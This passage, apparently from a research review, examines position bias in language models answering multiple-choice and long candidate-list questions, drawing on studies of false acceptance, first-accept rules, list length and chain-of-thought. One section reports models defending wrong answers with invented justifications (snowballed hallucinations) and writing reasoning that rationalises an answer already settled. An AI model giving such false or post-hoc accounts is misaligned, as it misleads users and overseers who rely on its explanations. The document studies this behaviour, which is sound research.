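A model can also write a verdict on each option in turn and stop early. For example, it may write that A is correct and answer A without discussing B. But it doesn't have to stop there, and it can see the whole list even when it judges the first option. It also doesn't have to follow list order, though models probably tend to. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models lists of 5 to 20 questions worth different numbers of points. When the hardest and least valuable questions came first, the two strongest models still mostly worked from the top of the list. The correlation between a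 question's place in the list and the order of solving stayed near 0.6, and scores fell by 16 to 19 points on average. These were separate questions, not options of one question, so the result is only indirect evidence that models check options in list order.

In the remaining procedure, a program outside the model controls the sequence. It shows the model one candidate at a time, asks whether it is correct, and always stops at the first yes, so the model never sees the candidates after the accepted one.

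Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, built a system of this third kind, called DiSP. Its candidates are sets of solved examples to put in a prompt, not answer options. A small judge model estimates whether the main model will answer correctly with a given set, and the program takes the first set whose estimate passes a threshold. If none passes within the budget, it takes a random one. Across five text-classification tasks, Llama 3 8B averaged 77.6% with DiSP and 73.3% with a single random set. The program draws the candidates at random, so the experiment can't show whether an early place is an advantage.

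DiSP shows when it is sensible to stop at the first acceptable candidate. Many sets of examples may work for the same query, and finding the best one takes a lot of computation. But a multiple-choice question usually has only one right option, so an option that passes the check without being the best is wrong.

### What a single pass can work out about an option

Researchers have proposed that models have a "correct-answer feature", a pattern in their internal activity at the end of each option that works as a score for how correct the option is. If this feature existed for every question, the model would in effect judge the options one by one while reading them.

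The score for the first option could depend on the question and that option, but not on anything after it. This is enough for the radiator question, since "heat" is right whatever follows it. But for "Which of these cities is furthest north?", the model cannot tell whether Oslo is right until it reads the other option, because Oslo is further north than Rome but not Tromsø. When the question comes after the options, the model cannot score the options as it reads them. So a correct-answer feature cannot be the only way models answer, even if some models use one where they can.

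*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found a related limit by moving a passage of context from before the question and options to after them. Models did worse with the passage last. They had already processed the options before reaching the passage, so their internal representations of the options could not take it into account. Forgetting was apparently not the cause, because the models could recall the options at least as well in this order.

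A model that answers in one pass may work some things out as it reads, but it chooses the letter at the end of the prompt, where it can compare all the options. Some of these models still do better when the correct option comes early. Khan and L found that Laya, the small decision model described earlier, was 77.1% accurate with the correct option first and 67.0% with it last. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a study of another one-pass decision model, fitted a straight line to accuracy by position in six tests. In four of them, accuracy fell significantly, by 6.4 to 8.1 points from the first position to the last. The authors added this analysis after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

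These models score every option without writing anything, so they cannot have stopped early. Training on other examples also reduced the gap in Laya, to 88.6% against 85.7%. When the options in the training examples were shuffled, the figures were 85.3% and 86.9%, a small gap in the other direction. A preference for earlier options is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model checked the options one at a time. It may come from training or from the left-to-right design, which a later section discusses.

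### The first-accept rule

A simple calculation shows how large the preference for earlier candidates can get when checking stops early. The model is illustrative and does not describe how any real system works.

A checker goes down a list of K options and answers with the first one it accepts. The correct option is at position j. If the checker reaches the correct option, it accepts it with probability a. It accepts each wrong option it reaches with probability f, independently of the others. If it accepts none, it picks one of the K options at random.

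The checker can be right in two ways:

1. It rejects the j − 1 wrong options above the correct one and then accepts the correct one. The probability is a(1 − f)^(j−1).
2. It rejects all K options, including the correct one, and then guesses correctly. The probability is (1 − a)(1 − f)^(K−1) / K.

Adding them gives

accuracy at position j = a(1 − f)^(j−1) + (1 − a)(1 − f)^(K−1) / K

For four options, with a = 0.9 and f = 0.1:

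| Position of the correct option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 67.4% |

The difference in accuracy between first and last place is a × (1 − (1 − f)^(K−1)), or 24.4 points here. It depends mostly on f, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong option. If f is zero, the difference disappears and accuracy is 92.5% at every position, even though the checker still misses the correct option one time in ten. If the checker always recognises the correct option but f stays at 0.1, the difference grows to 27.1 points. Under this rule, the early preference therefore comes from accepting wrong options rather than from missing the correct one.

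The rule also predicts which wrong options the checker will choose. With the correct option at D, 36% of its errors fall on A, 33% on B and 30% on C. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) also kept the correct answer at D, and swapped the options at A and B. On school science questions, models that chose a wrong option preferred whichever came first. This result fits the first-accept rule, but it also fits a simple preference for the first position, and at f = 0.1 the rule predicts only slightly more errors on A than on B.

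Checking candidates one at a time doesn't have to favour the earlier ones, because a program can score every option before choosing. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) sent each option in its own request, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and chose the option with the highest score. Position can't affect these scores because the model is never given a list.

Order can still matter when options tie, however. For GPT-4.1 mini, two or more options shared the top score on 14.9% of MMLU questions, and the correct option was among them on 12.7% of all questions. The correct option alone had the top score on another 77.4%. The study broke ties using fixed identifiers unrelated to the displayed order. Had it taken the first tied option in the list, accuracy would have been 90.1% with the correct option always first and 77.4% with it always last. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives 88.8% and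 83.9%. Choosing the first tied option can therefore create a gap of 5 to 13 points even if the model has no preference for a position.

Some strong preferences for the first candidate may also come from real ties, where the candidates are equally good. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) had a model choose among four candidate answers shown together, one of which, the anchor, was normally first. The model chose the first candidate 79% of the time. When the researchers reshuffled the candidates, it still chose the first 67.5% of the time, and it chose the anchor only 28% of the time. In some cases all four candidates amounted to the same answer, so choosing the first was no worse than choosing another.

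When the candidates did differ, favouring the earlier ones helped if the best candidate was already first. In 81 cases where no alternative improved on the anchor, moving the anchor from the top lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3%. In 28 cases where the anchor was wrong and an alternative was right, reshuffling raised accuracy from 46.4% to 64.3%, though that is only five more correct choices.

### What changes when the verdicts are not independent

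The formula multiplies the rejection probabilities, which is valid only if the model's verdicts on the wrong options are independent. They are unlikely to be, because a model that doesn't understand a question will probably accept several of its wrong options, while one that does may accept none.

The table compares four cases with the same a and the same average f of 0.1. They differ only in the pattern of false acceptances, except that in the last row the checker also takes the final option automatically once it has rejected the others.

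| Pattern of false acceptances | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91.8% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| All wrong options pass on one question in ten, none on the rest | 92.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| One tempting option passes 30% of the time, the others never | 91.8% | 82.8% | 73.8% | 64.8% |
| Independent, with the last option taken by elimination | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

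If the false acceptances are concentrated in a few hard questions, the correct option has an advantage only in first place, because one wrong option above it lowers accuracy as much as three. If each question has a single tempting wrong option, and the wrong options are in random order, accuracy falls linearly as the correct option moves down the list, because each step makes it more likely that the tempting option is above it. Elimination helps when the correct option is last, since a checker that has rejected the other three can choose it without having to recognise it as correct.

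A first-accept rule is compatible with a steady decline in accuracy from A to D, like the one Tamba found in some lower-tier models, and also with a drop after A followed by level accuracy. Because the rule allows so many patterns, it is hard to test from accuracy by position alone. A better test would measure a and f for each question and check whether they predict which questions' answers change when the options are reordered.

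*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) partly carries out such a test. The researchers had an open model judge each option by itself, which gave them a ranking that order could not affect. They then showed the model the full list in two orders. When its answer changed, it usually switched between options it had ranked in its top three. This is consistent with the tempting-rival case, but equally consistent with a model that compares all the options at once and chooses between close ones based on position, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's results on the two leading options also suggested.

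### How often models accept wrong options

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence of false acceptance in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under every order of the options, then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. A model that picks "heat" in all 24 orders should also reject "light" when asked about it alone.

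It often did not. The first two columns of figures show how often each model accepted correct and wrong options from MMLU, with no solved examples in the prompt. The last two show the results of putting those rates into the first-accept formula for four options.

| Model | Accepts correct option | Accepts wrong option | Predicted accuracy, correct option first | Predicted accuracy, correct option last |
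|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 27.0% | 95.6% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 34.1% | 94.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 31.5% | 88.6% | 29.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 41.2% | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 56.3% | 93.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.3% | 47.5% | 71.4% | 11.2% |

These false acceptance rates are far above the 10% in the illustration, so a program that stopped at the first yes would do very badly. Llama 3 70B accepted wrong options slightly more often than the smaller 8B model. Including two solved examples in the prompt made little difference to these rates.

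But the models had answered every one of these questions correctly wherever the correct option was placed, so their actual accuracy with the correct option last was 100%, not 7% or 37%. When given the whole list, they were therefore not applying a first-accept rule to the same verdicts they gave in isolation. This is the clearest evidence against using the rule to explain direct answering. It leaves open whether the rule applies to the questions that the filter removed, or to models that write out a verdict on each option.

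Wang and colleagues instead propose that models choose the least incorrect option. A model may regard several options as acceptable and still consistently rank one of them highest. To test this, they took questions the models had answered wrongly and asked the models to select every option that seemed correct. On MMLU, GPT-4o included the correct option in 89.9% of its selections and its earlier wrong choice in 90.8%, so it must have selected both at least 80.7% of the time. The corresponding minimum for Llama 3 8B is 55.2%.

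This is good evidence that the models accept more than one option, although inviting them to choose several may encourage them to do so. A model that selected every option would score 100% on both measures.

Their measurement of confidence is less convincing. In the open models, average confidence in the most plausible wrong option was between 83.6% and 99.4% of average confidence in the correct one. But they calculated the average for wrong options only from cases where the model had mistakenly accepted one. Leaving out the cases where it had rejected them makes the two averages look closer.

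### Choosing an option without accepting it

Questions with no right answer seem to give an even simpler test, since any choice is wrong. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to respond only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the true sum. GPT-4o never passed, although it scored 100% when one of the options was right.

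The instruction asked for a letter and the model gave one, so this does not show a false acceptance rate of 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1% of the time under the plain instruction but 99% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the answer might not be listed, so it could evidently tell that both options were wrong. GPT-4o passed only 0.9% of the time with the same warning.

Góral and colleagues also replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose a noun every time, though it is very unlikely that either model judged the noun to be the sum of two numbers. Llama 3.1 405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B refused every time.

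Training seems to affect the results a lot, but not always in the same direction. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the additions under the plain instruction, while the version trained on human preferences passed 16%. The preference-trained version of DeepSeekMath-7B passed 100%, against 12% for the version trained only to follow instructions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised scores substantially in the models tested. People make the same mistake. In a parallel study, 14 of 50 participants missed all three trick questions mixed in among 27 ordinary ones. Participants caught about two of the three on average, so the other 36 must have caught nearly all of them.

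Letting the model refuse removes part of this problem. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless tokens and told the models they could reply "no answer". On MMLU questions that each model had answered correctly in every order, GPT-4o replied "no answer" 59.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 32.8%. Otherwise, the models chose an option they had never picked when the correct one was available.

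Models may also choose the option nearest to their answer without judging any option correct. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that when a model's calculated result was not listed, it often chose the closest number rather than an option stating that the others were wrong. Finding the closest number requires comparing the whole list, so a model that stopped at the first acceptable option might never reach it.

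### The same model can accept or reject, depending on how it is asked

Under a first-accept rule, a model must decide whether an option is good enough, whereas choosing the best of several only requires ranking them. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) show that a model can be excellent at ranking options and poor at deciding whether one is good enough. They tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on sums such as 674 + 27 − 60, with three candidate answers and a "None" option.

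Jev chose the correct answer 99% of the time when it was on the menu, but chose "None" only 7% of the time when the correct answer was missing. For the sum above, which comes to 641, the candidates were 642, 639 and 644, and Jev picked 639. The menus did not cause these errors, since the open reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B solved all of the arithmetic ones, whether or not they included the correct answer.

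Jev could do the arithmetic too. Zhong and colleagues asked it a separate question about each candidate, with all three questions in one request. They tried two formats with the same wording, which differed only in a technical field that specified the type of answer. One format specified a choice between "true" and "false", and the other a Boolean value, which is the programming type for yes or no.

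| Format | All verdicts right, answer present | All verdicts right, answer missing | Menus with several candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false choice | 61% | 27% | 55 of 200 |
| Boolean value | 97% | 99% | 3 of 200 |

The last column matters most for order because a program that stopped at the first yes would give an answer that depended on the order of the candidates in exactly those menus where Jev accepted more than one. Those menus made up 27.5% of the total in one format and 1.5% in the other, for the same model and the same sums. So a model has no single false acceptance rate, and a rate measured in one format may be a poor guide to what the model does in another.

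The true/false verdicts went wrong mainly because the passing threshold, a score of 0.5, was too low. In 98.5% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate, the correct one had the higher score, but many wrong candidates also scored above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.74, a value chosen on separate problems, increased fully correct verdicts from 61% to 86% when the correct answer was among the candidates and from 27% to 90% when it was missing. A higher threshold would presumably also make a program that stops at the first "yes" less dependent on order, though the study did not test such a program.

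Their figures also show that a single f can fit badly. If Jev had rejected every wrong candidate independently and at the same rate, the 27% result would put that rate at about 65%, the cube root of 0.27. It could then have got all three verdicts right on at most 42% of the answer-present menus, because that requires rejecting both wrong candidates. It actually did so on 61%. Part of the reason may be that the answer-missing menus contained a number only one away from the true answer. On a set of inventory problems, correct use of "None" rose from 20% when the candidates were off by 1 to 5, to 88% when they were off by about 200.

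The order of the options seems to have contributed little to these errors. Zhong and colleagues took 40 inventory problems on which Jev had failed to reject the candidates and moved "None" to each of the four positions. This corrected at most five of them.

### How a model defends an option it has accepted

False acceptance can favour early options even if the model checks the rest. Once the model has written that A is correct, that sentence is part of the text it continues from. It may then reject B, C and D because rejecting them is consistent with that sentence.

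In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) documented this kind of commitment in GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that the models could not reliably answer without working through the steps. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a set of flights connected two cities. Both models gave yes or no as their first token more than 95% of the time. Their average accuracy was only 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4.

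The models then justified their wrong answers with false statements. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9685. Zhang and colleagues call these statements snowballed hallucinations, because to support an earlier mistake, the model makes another that it could have avoided. When they asked each model about its own false claims one at a time in a fresh session, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. All the claims tested were false, so a general tendency to answer no would raise both figures.

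The hypothesis about sequential evaluation depends on this sort of error, in which the model gives a false reason that it would reject if asked about it separately. But in these experiments the model committed to an answer before giving any reasons. That explains why a model might keep a wrong verdict on A through the rest of the list, but not why it accepted A in the first place. The questions also had no list of options, so they can't show an advantage for early ones.

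Reasoning first greatly reduced errors but did not eliminate them. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", the models answered all the senator questions correctly and made errors on at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight problems. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed hallucination. In one flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then used the nonexistent flight in its route.

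*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) compared a prompt that asked for the answer first with one that asked for the reasoning first. In a pilot test, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 7 of 30 questions. Similarly, when models made the familiar error of saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they gave the wrong answer in the first sentence and then defended it. These models are old, and current ones usually reason before they answer, so the rates probably no longer apply.

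The reasoning that a model writes before its answer may also partly justify a choice it has already made. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models, including the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, at different points and made them answer immediately. The answer often settled early, and a large share of the reasoning came after its last change. If a model has settled on A before it writes about B, its remarks on B play no part in the choice, even if they appear to. A transcript that goes through the options in order is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its answer by checking them in that order.

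Models also do not always follow their own written judgments. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a medical language model that correctly chose D, candidiasis, when answering directly. When asked to reason, it began going through the options and noted that tuberculosis, option A, is "rare in children", but then chose A. It had given a reason to reject A and no false reason to accept it. A rule of accepting the first option supported by a hallucinated reason would not produce that answer, although a simple preference for A could.

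## Does the advantage of early candidates grow with doubt and with longer lists?

Longer lists lower the accuracy of nearly every model tested. Some models also favor early options much more strongly as the list grows, but others still show almost no preference, and one does better when the correct answer comes late. Order usually has a larger effect when a model is unsure, but the model can then favor either end of the list.

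### Lists of 5 to 640 candidates

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of long lists. It tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on lists of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 candidates, with exactly one correct. The tasks included finding the right passage for a question (HotpotQA), choosing a diagnosis from hospital records (MIMIC), classifying scientific papers, and answering MMLU-Pro questions. Most tests used 200 questions per task and had the models answer directly.

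Accuracy fell on every task, but by very different amounts. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and the list positions of the options the models chose on MIMIC.

| Model | HotpotQA, 5 candidates | HotpotQA, 160 candidates | MIMIC choices in first fifth of 160 | MIMIC choices in last fifth of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% | 69% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3% | 62.2% | 81% | 1% |
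| Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% | 46% | 9% |

Each fifth of the list held about 20% of the correct candidates. Llama chose from the last fifth only 1% of the time, so it could have been right on at most about one in twenty of the questions whose correct candidate was there. All three models favored early candidates more strongly as the list got longer.

Stronger models stay accurate on longer lists than weaker ones do. On MIMIC, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Qwen3-30B scored about 9% with 640. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4's accuracy fell more when the correct candidate came late in the list.

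Lin and colleagues also measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct candidate and the strongest wrong one, where a score is the log-probability of writing that candidate's number. As the list grew from 5 to 160 candidates on HotpotQA, the average gap, adjusted for the length of the number, shrank from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B. It fell from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini.

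They attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the correct answer, because the wrong candidates' scores stayed fairly stable. The probabilities make this less clear. In one model, the correct answer's probability halved from 0.88 to 0.44 while its strongest rival's doubled from 0.11 to 0.22, which are equal changes on a log scale. The gap between the correct answer's score and its strongest rival's is also nearly equivalent to accuracy, since a model that picks its highest-scoring candidate is wrong exactly when the gap is negative. The shrinking gap is therefore more a description of the loss of accuracy than an explanation for it.

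### Inserting the correct answer at different places

To see how an early preference costs accuracy, Lin and colleagues ran an insertion experiment:

1. Fix the wrong candidates and find the one the model scores highest before the correct answer is in the list. This is the favourite.
2. Insert the correct answer at a chosen place, leaving the wrong candidates as they are.
3. Record whether the model still answers with the favourite, and whether the favourite is still the strongest wrong candidate.
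4. Repeat with the correct answer at other places.

As the correct answer moved down a list of 80 HotpotQA candidates, Llama 3.1 8B gave it a lower probability and more often kept its favourite candidate. Other models showed the same pattern when classifying scientific papers, though some of the stronger ones recovered slightly when the correct answer was near the very end.

Lin and colleagues conclude that later candidates progressively lose the power to overturn an earlier preference. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the declining influence of later candidates than for an earlier preference. A model that answers directly reads the whole list before choosing, and the favourite comes from a separate run, so the model never held a preference that it then failed to revise. If it misses the correct answer, it will usually choose the favourite anyway. Moving the favourite while keeping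 the correct answer in place would test whether the favourite benefits from coming earlier.

### Prompt length, numbering and attention

A list of 160 candidates also makes the prompt very long, and length alone might lower accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding 235 to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without changing the candidates. On HotpotQA, average accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +6.4 points, depending on the model. On MIMIC it fell by 2.5 to 6.5 points, so length does lower accuracy there, but by much less than the 76 points Phi-4-mini lost on the same task when the list grew from 5 to 160 candidates.

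The padding was less demanding than a real list because it repeated one 47-token passage, which is easy to ignore, and added at most about half as many tokens as 155 more HotpotQA candidates. A second control, which lengthened the wrong candidates, did not consistently reproduce the loss either.

The early preference might also be a preference for small numbers as labels. To test this, Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, giving the first candidate the largest number. A preference for small numbers would then have pulled choices towards the end of the list, but models still favoured early candidates on all three tasks tested. Ovcharov's relabelling test did not include this control.

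The remaining control concerned attention, the weight a model gives each part of the text while processing the next token. With 80 HotpotQA candidates, Llama spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to later candidates, yet both mostly chose early ones. The total attention a candidate receives is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model chooses it. Position could still affect the choice through attention, because a few attention heads may matter far more than the rest, as Yang and colleagues found for labels.

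### One hundred Korean sentences

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked five models to find the one misspelt sentence in a list of 4 to 100 Korean sentences. They used the same 30 misspelt sentences throughout, so only the surrounding sentences and the order changed. For each one, at each list length, they drew new correct sentences and shuffled the list 1,000 times. Three spelling checkers had to agree on every sentence.

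The table gives the results when the correct sentences came from the full range of difficulty. The last column is the share of choices that fell in the first ten places minus the share of correct answers in those places.

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Surplus in first ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 3 points |
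| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1 point |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 53 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31 points |

All five models lost accuracy, but only the last two favored options near the start of the list. A.X-4.0, a Korean model, favored later options, choosing from the last twenty positions 23% of the time and from the first twenty 8% of the time. Some of these models can reason before they give a number, so some of the results may not be direct answers.

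A second version used only simpler sentences, so the lists were just as long but much less confusing. The surplus of choices in the first ten places fell to 9 points for HyperCLOVA X and 2 for EXAONE, so a list of 100 options does not by itself make choices crowd into the early places. However, EXAONE's accuracy still fell by about 53 points, according to a fitted straight line, as the correct answer moved from the first tenth of the list to the last.

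Lee and Son also divided the harder lists into more and less difficult ones. HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE favoured early candidates in both groups, which suggests a general tendency on this task more than a response to doubt about a particular list. But their accuracies were 21% and 14%, so few of these lists can have been easy for them.

Irrelevant text affected the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 only modestly, but irrelevant English prose in the prompt cut HyperCLOVA X's accuracy on the easier 100-option lists by up to 48 points.

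In Laya, the small decision model, the early advantage barely grew with length. The declines already mentioned from *Rigel-Ladon* were 6.4 and 7.6 points with 12 options, and both were about 8 points with 24. Another set of 12-option questions showed no trend. The comparison is loose because the two lengths used partly different questions, but the change was much smaller than in Lin and colleagues' models.

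### Removing the evidence from two-option questions

Longer lists usually also increase a model's doubt, because each added option may be another plausible answer. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied doubt while keeping the number of options at two. In the first version, each of 7,609 Italian questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the options were the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The second version removed the passage. The third replaced both options with irrelevant answers, so neither was right.

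| Model | With passage, correct first / second | Without passage, correct first / second | Both wrong, chose first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% | 64.8% / 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% | 41.1% / 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% | 61.6% / 26.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% | 25.6% / 52.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% | 70.5% / 28.8% |

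When the models were given the passage, order changed accuracy by about 2 points or less in every model except Llama. Without the passage, order had a larger effect in all five models, but Gemini 2 and Phi-4 now did better when the correct answer came second. When both answers were wrong, Phi-4 favoured the first option instead. Doubt therefore increased the effect of order but did not consistently favour early options.

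Invalid replies account for part of the gap. Llama gave 507 of them when the correct answer came first and 2,026 when it came second, and the accuracies appear to count these as wrong. Excluding them reduces Llama's gap in the condition without the passage from 37 points to about 32. The instruction also changed when the passage was removed, telling the model to pick the more plausible answer even if neither seemed right.

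The preference for later options was even clearer when the models compared arguments. Labruna and colleagues showed them pairs of replies from an online debating forum, without the post they answered, and asked which was more persuasive. All five models did much better when the reply that had changed the poster's mind came second. Gemma's accuracy was 82.3% in that order and 30.2% when the order was reversed. The researchers suggest that models have learned from online discussions that a later argument often rebuts an earlier one. On pairs of answers that people had rated for usefulness, four of the same models did better when the preferred answer came first, so whether a model favors earlier or later options depends on the task as well as the model.

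### Which options the answer moves between

Labruna and colleagues created doubt by removing evidence. *Consider, Then Choose* measured the doubt already present in ordinary questions by turning the model's separate verdict on each option into a probability.

Qwen3-8B's flip rate on two classification tasks rose from about 5% with 2 options to 17.0% and 18.7% with 20, and Gemma 4 12B's rose from about 3% to 7.7% and 14.3%. Most of the separate probability was on very few options. With 20 options, Qwen's top three had 99.9% of it on 83% of the questions in one task and 93% in the other.

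For both models and both tasks, at least one of the two answers in a flip was among the model's top three options in 90% or more of flips. Both answers were in the top three in 70% to 80% of flips for three of the four combinations of model and task, but in only 43% for Qwen on banking queries. So the answer can also move to or from an option that the model ranked low.

Flips were much more common when the model's top option had a lower separate probability. With 20 options, Qwen changed 38% of its answers when that probability was below 0.9, about 17% when it was between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7% when it was above 0.999. As the list grew from 2 to 20 options, the share of questions below 0.9 rose from 7% to 24%, and the share above 0.999 fell from 82% to 43%.

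By a rough estimate from these figures, doubt accounts for a little over half of the increase in the overall flip rate. If the three flip rates had been the same at both lengths, the change in certainty would have raised the overall rate from about 10% to 18%, but it actually rose from 5% to 18%. The rest of the increase must come from longer lists making answers less stable at a similar level of certainty.

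A further test complicates the idea of a contest between close rivals, because the order of options that Qwen had practically ruled out also affected its answers. When the researchers kept Qwen's top three options in their places, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17, 15.3% of the answers changed. Shuffling only the top three among their own places changed 14.0%, and shuffling all 20 changed 17.8%. If a model checked options in order and stopped at the first acceptable one, the order of options it was certain to reject would not affect its answer.

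### Testing the first-accept rule on longer lists

Under the first-accept rule, adding options should hardly affect accuracy when the correct one is first, because a checker usually stops there. In the earlier illustration, accuracy in first place falls only from 91.8% with four options to 90.0% with 100. Almost all of the fall in average accuracy must therefore come from correct options further down. So if a model follows this rule and loses accuracy on longer lists, its accuracy must also fall as the correct option moves down the list.

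We can test this with Lee and Son's results. For each model, exactly one pair of acceptance rates reproduces its average accuracy at both 4 and 100 options. Those rates predict how far accuracy should fall as the correct answer moves down the 100-option list. Both columns of changes below are measured along fitted straight lines, from the first tenth of the list to the last.

| Model | False acceptance rate required | Predicted change | Measured change |
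|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3% | −23 points | −1 point |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | −42 points | −8 points |
| A.X-4.0 | 0.9% | −47 points | +29 points |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 4.6% | −68 points | −61 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 6.1% | −52 points | −44 points |

The rule describes HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE quite well. But a model that picks early places when unsure would produce a similar curve, so the fit doesn't prove that they check sentences one at a time. The rule fails badly for the other three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.3% with four options, but the fitted line puts it at only about 75% when the correct answer was in the first tenth of 100 options. Accuracy fell nearly as much for early correct answers as for late ones.

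Phi-4-mini's results on MIMIC are an intermediate case. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% with 5 candidates to 9.0% with 160, which the rule can reproduce with a false acceptance rate of about 7%. At that rate, the rule would put 91% of its choices in the first fifth of the list and about 1% in the last three fifths, but the measured shares were 69% and 15%. This mismatch counts only against the simplest version of the rule, because choices would be more spread out if the false acceptance rate varied between questions.

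*Rigel-Ladon* tested the released Laya model on 270 questions with 12 options each, in 24 random orders. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 81% depending on the correct option's position. With two options it was 95.2%, 14 points higher than at the best of the twelve positions. After further training, accuracy was 95% at the best position and 99.0% with two options.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It gave Jev, the commercial decision model described earlier, customer requests to classify, keeping the correct label and its strongest rival in the first two places and adding up to 253 other labels below them. When the added labels were unrelated, accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 81.4%. When they came from the same subject, accuracy did not fall with up to 64 options and was only 1.5 points lower with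 255.

These losses are close to what the first-accept rule predicts, but any model that can dismiss weak options would also show losses this small. The harder questions, where the correct label and its rival had both received at least 5% of the probability in a preliminary run, are more informative. On these, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 62.7% with unrelated labels and to 67.8% with related ones. The added labels also changed the odds between the first two options, typically by a factor of about 2.8 at 255 options with unrelated labels. Jev's choice between the first two evidently still depended on the options after them.

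If a model chooses a correct first option less often when the list is longer, the later options must have affected its decision. Comparing all the options at once would have this effect, because each added option could outscore the correct one. The effect can also occur when the model doesn't see the options together. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, fell from 74.7% to 57.8% on Rajput and colleagues' harder questions as the list grew to 255 options.

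*Rigel-Ladon* found that a simple formula of this kind describes Laya's losses well. If all rivals were equally strong, doubling their number would halve the odds of a correct answer. Real rivals are unequal, so the odds fall more slowly. On one set of questions, 11 rivals had the same effect as about 7.5 equal ones. Laya's accuracy with two options was 95.2%, or odds of about 20 to 1. Dividing those odds by 7.5 gives 2.6 to 1, or about 73%, and the measured accuracy with 12 options was 74%. The formula does not use position. It predicted accuracy well up to 24 options but overestimated it for a mixed list of 35.

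A model that checks options in order could still lose accuracy when the correct option comes first, if a longer list made it less likely to recognise and accept that option. In that case, accepting wrong options could not explain the whole loss.

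## Does chain-of-thought prompting move the preference toward later options?

Chain-of-thought prompting usually doesn't move the preference toward later options. On questions with a correct answer, written reasoning most often shrinks the effect of position. Where the effect grows, the model tends to choose an option it already favoured even more often. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, did switch from favouring the earlier option to favouring the later one when it reasoned, but it was choosing between investments, where neither choice is correct. It also favoured the second option on other investments without reasoning.

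### A smaller spread can hide a change of direction

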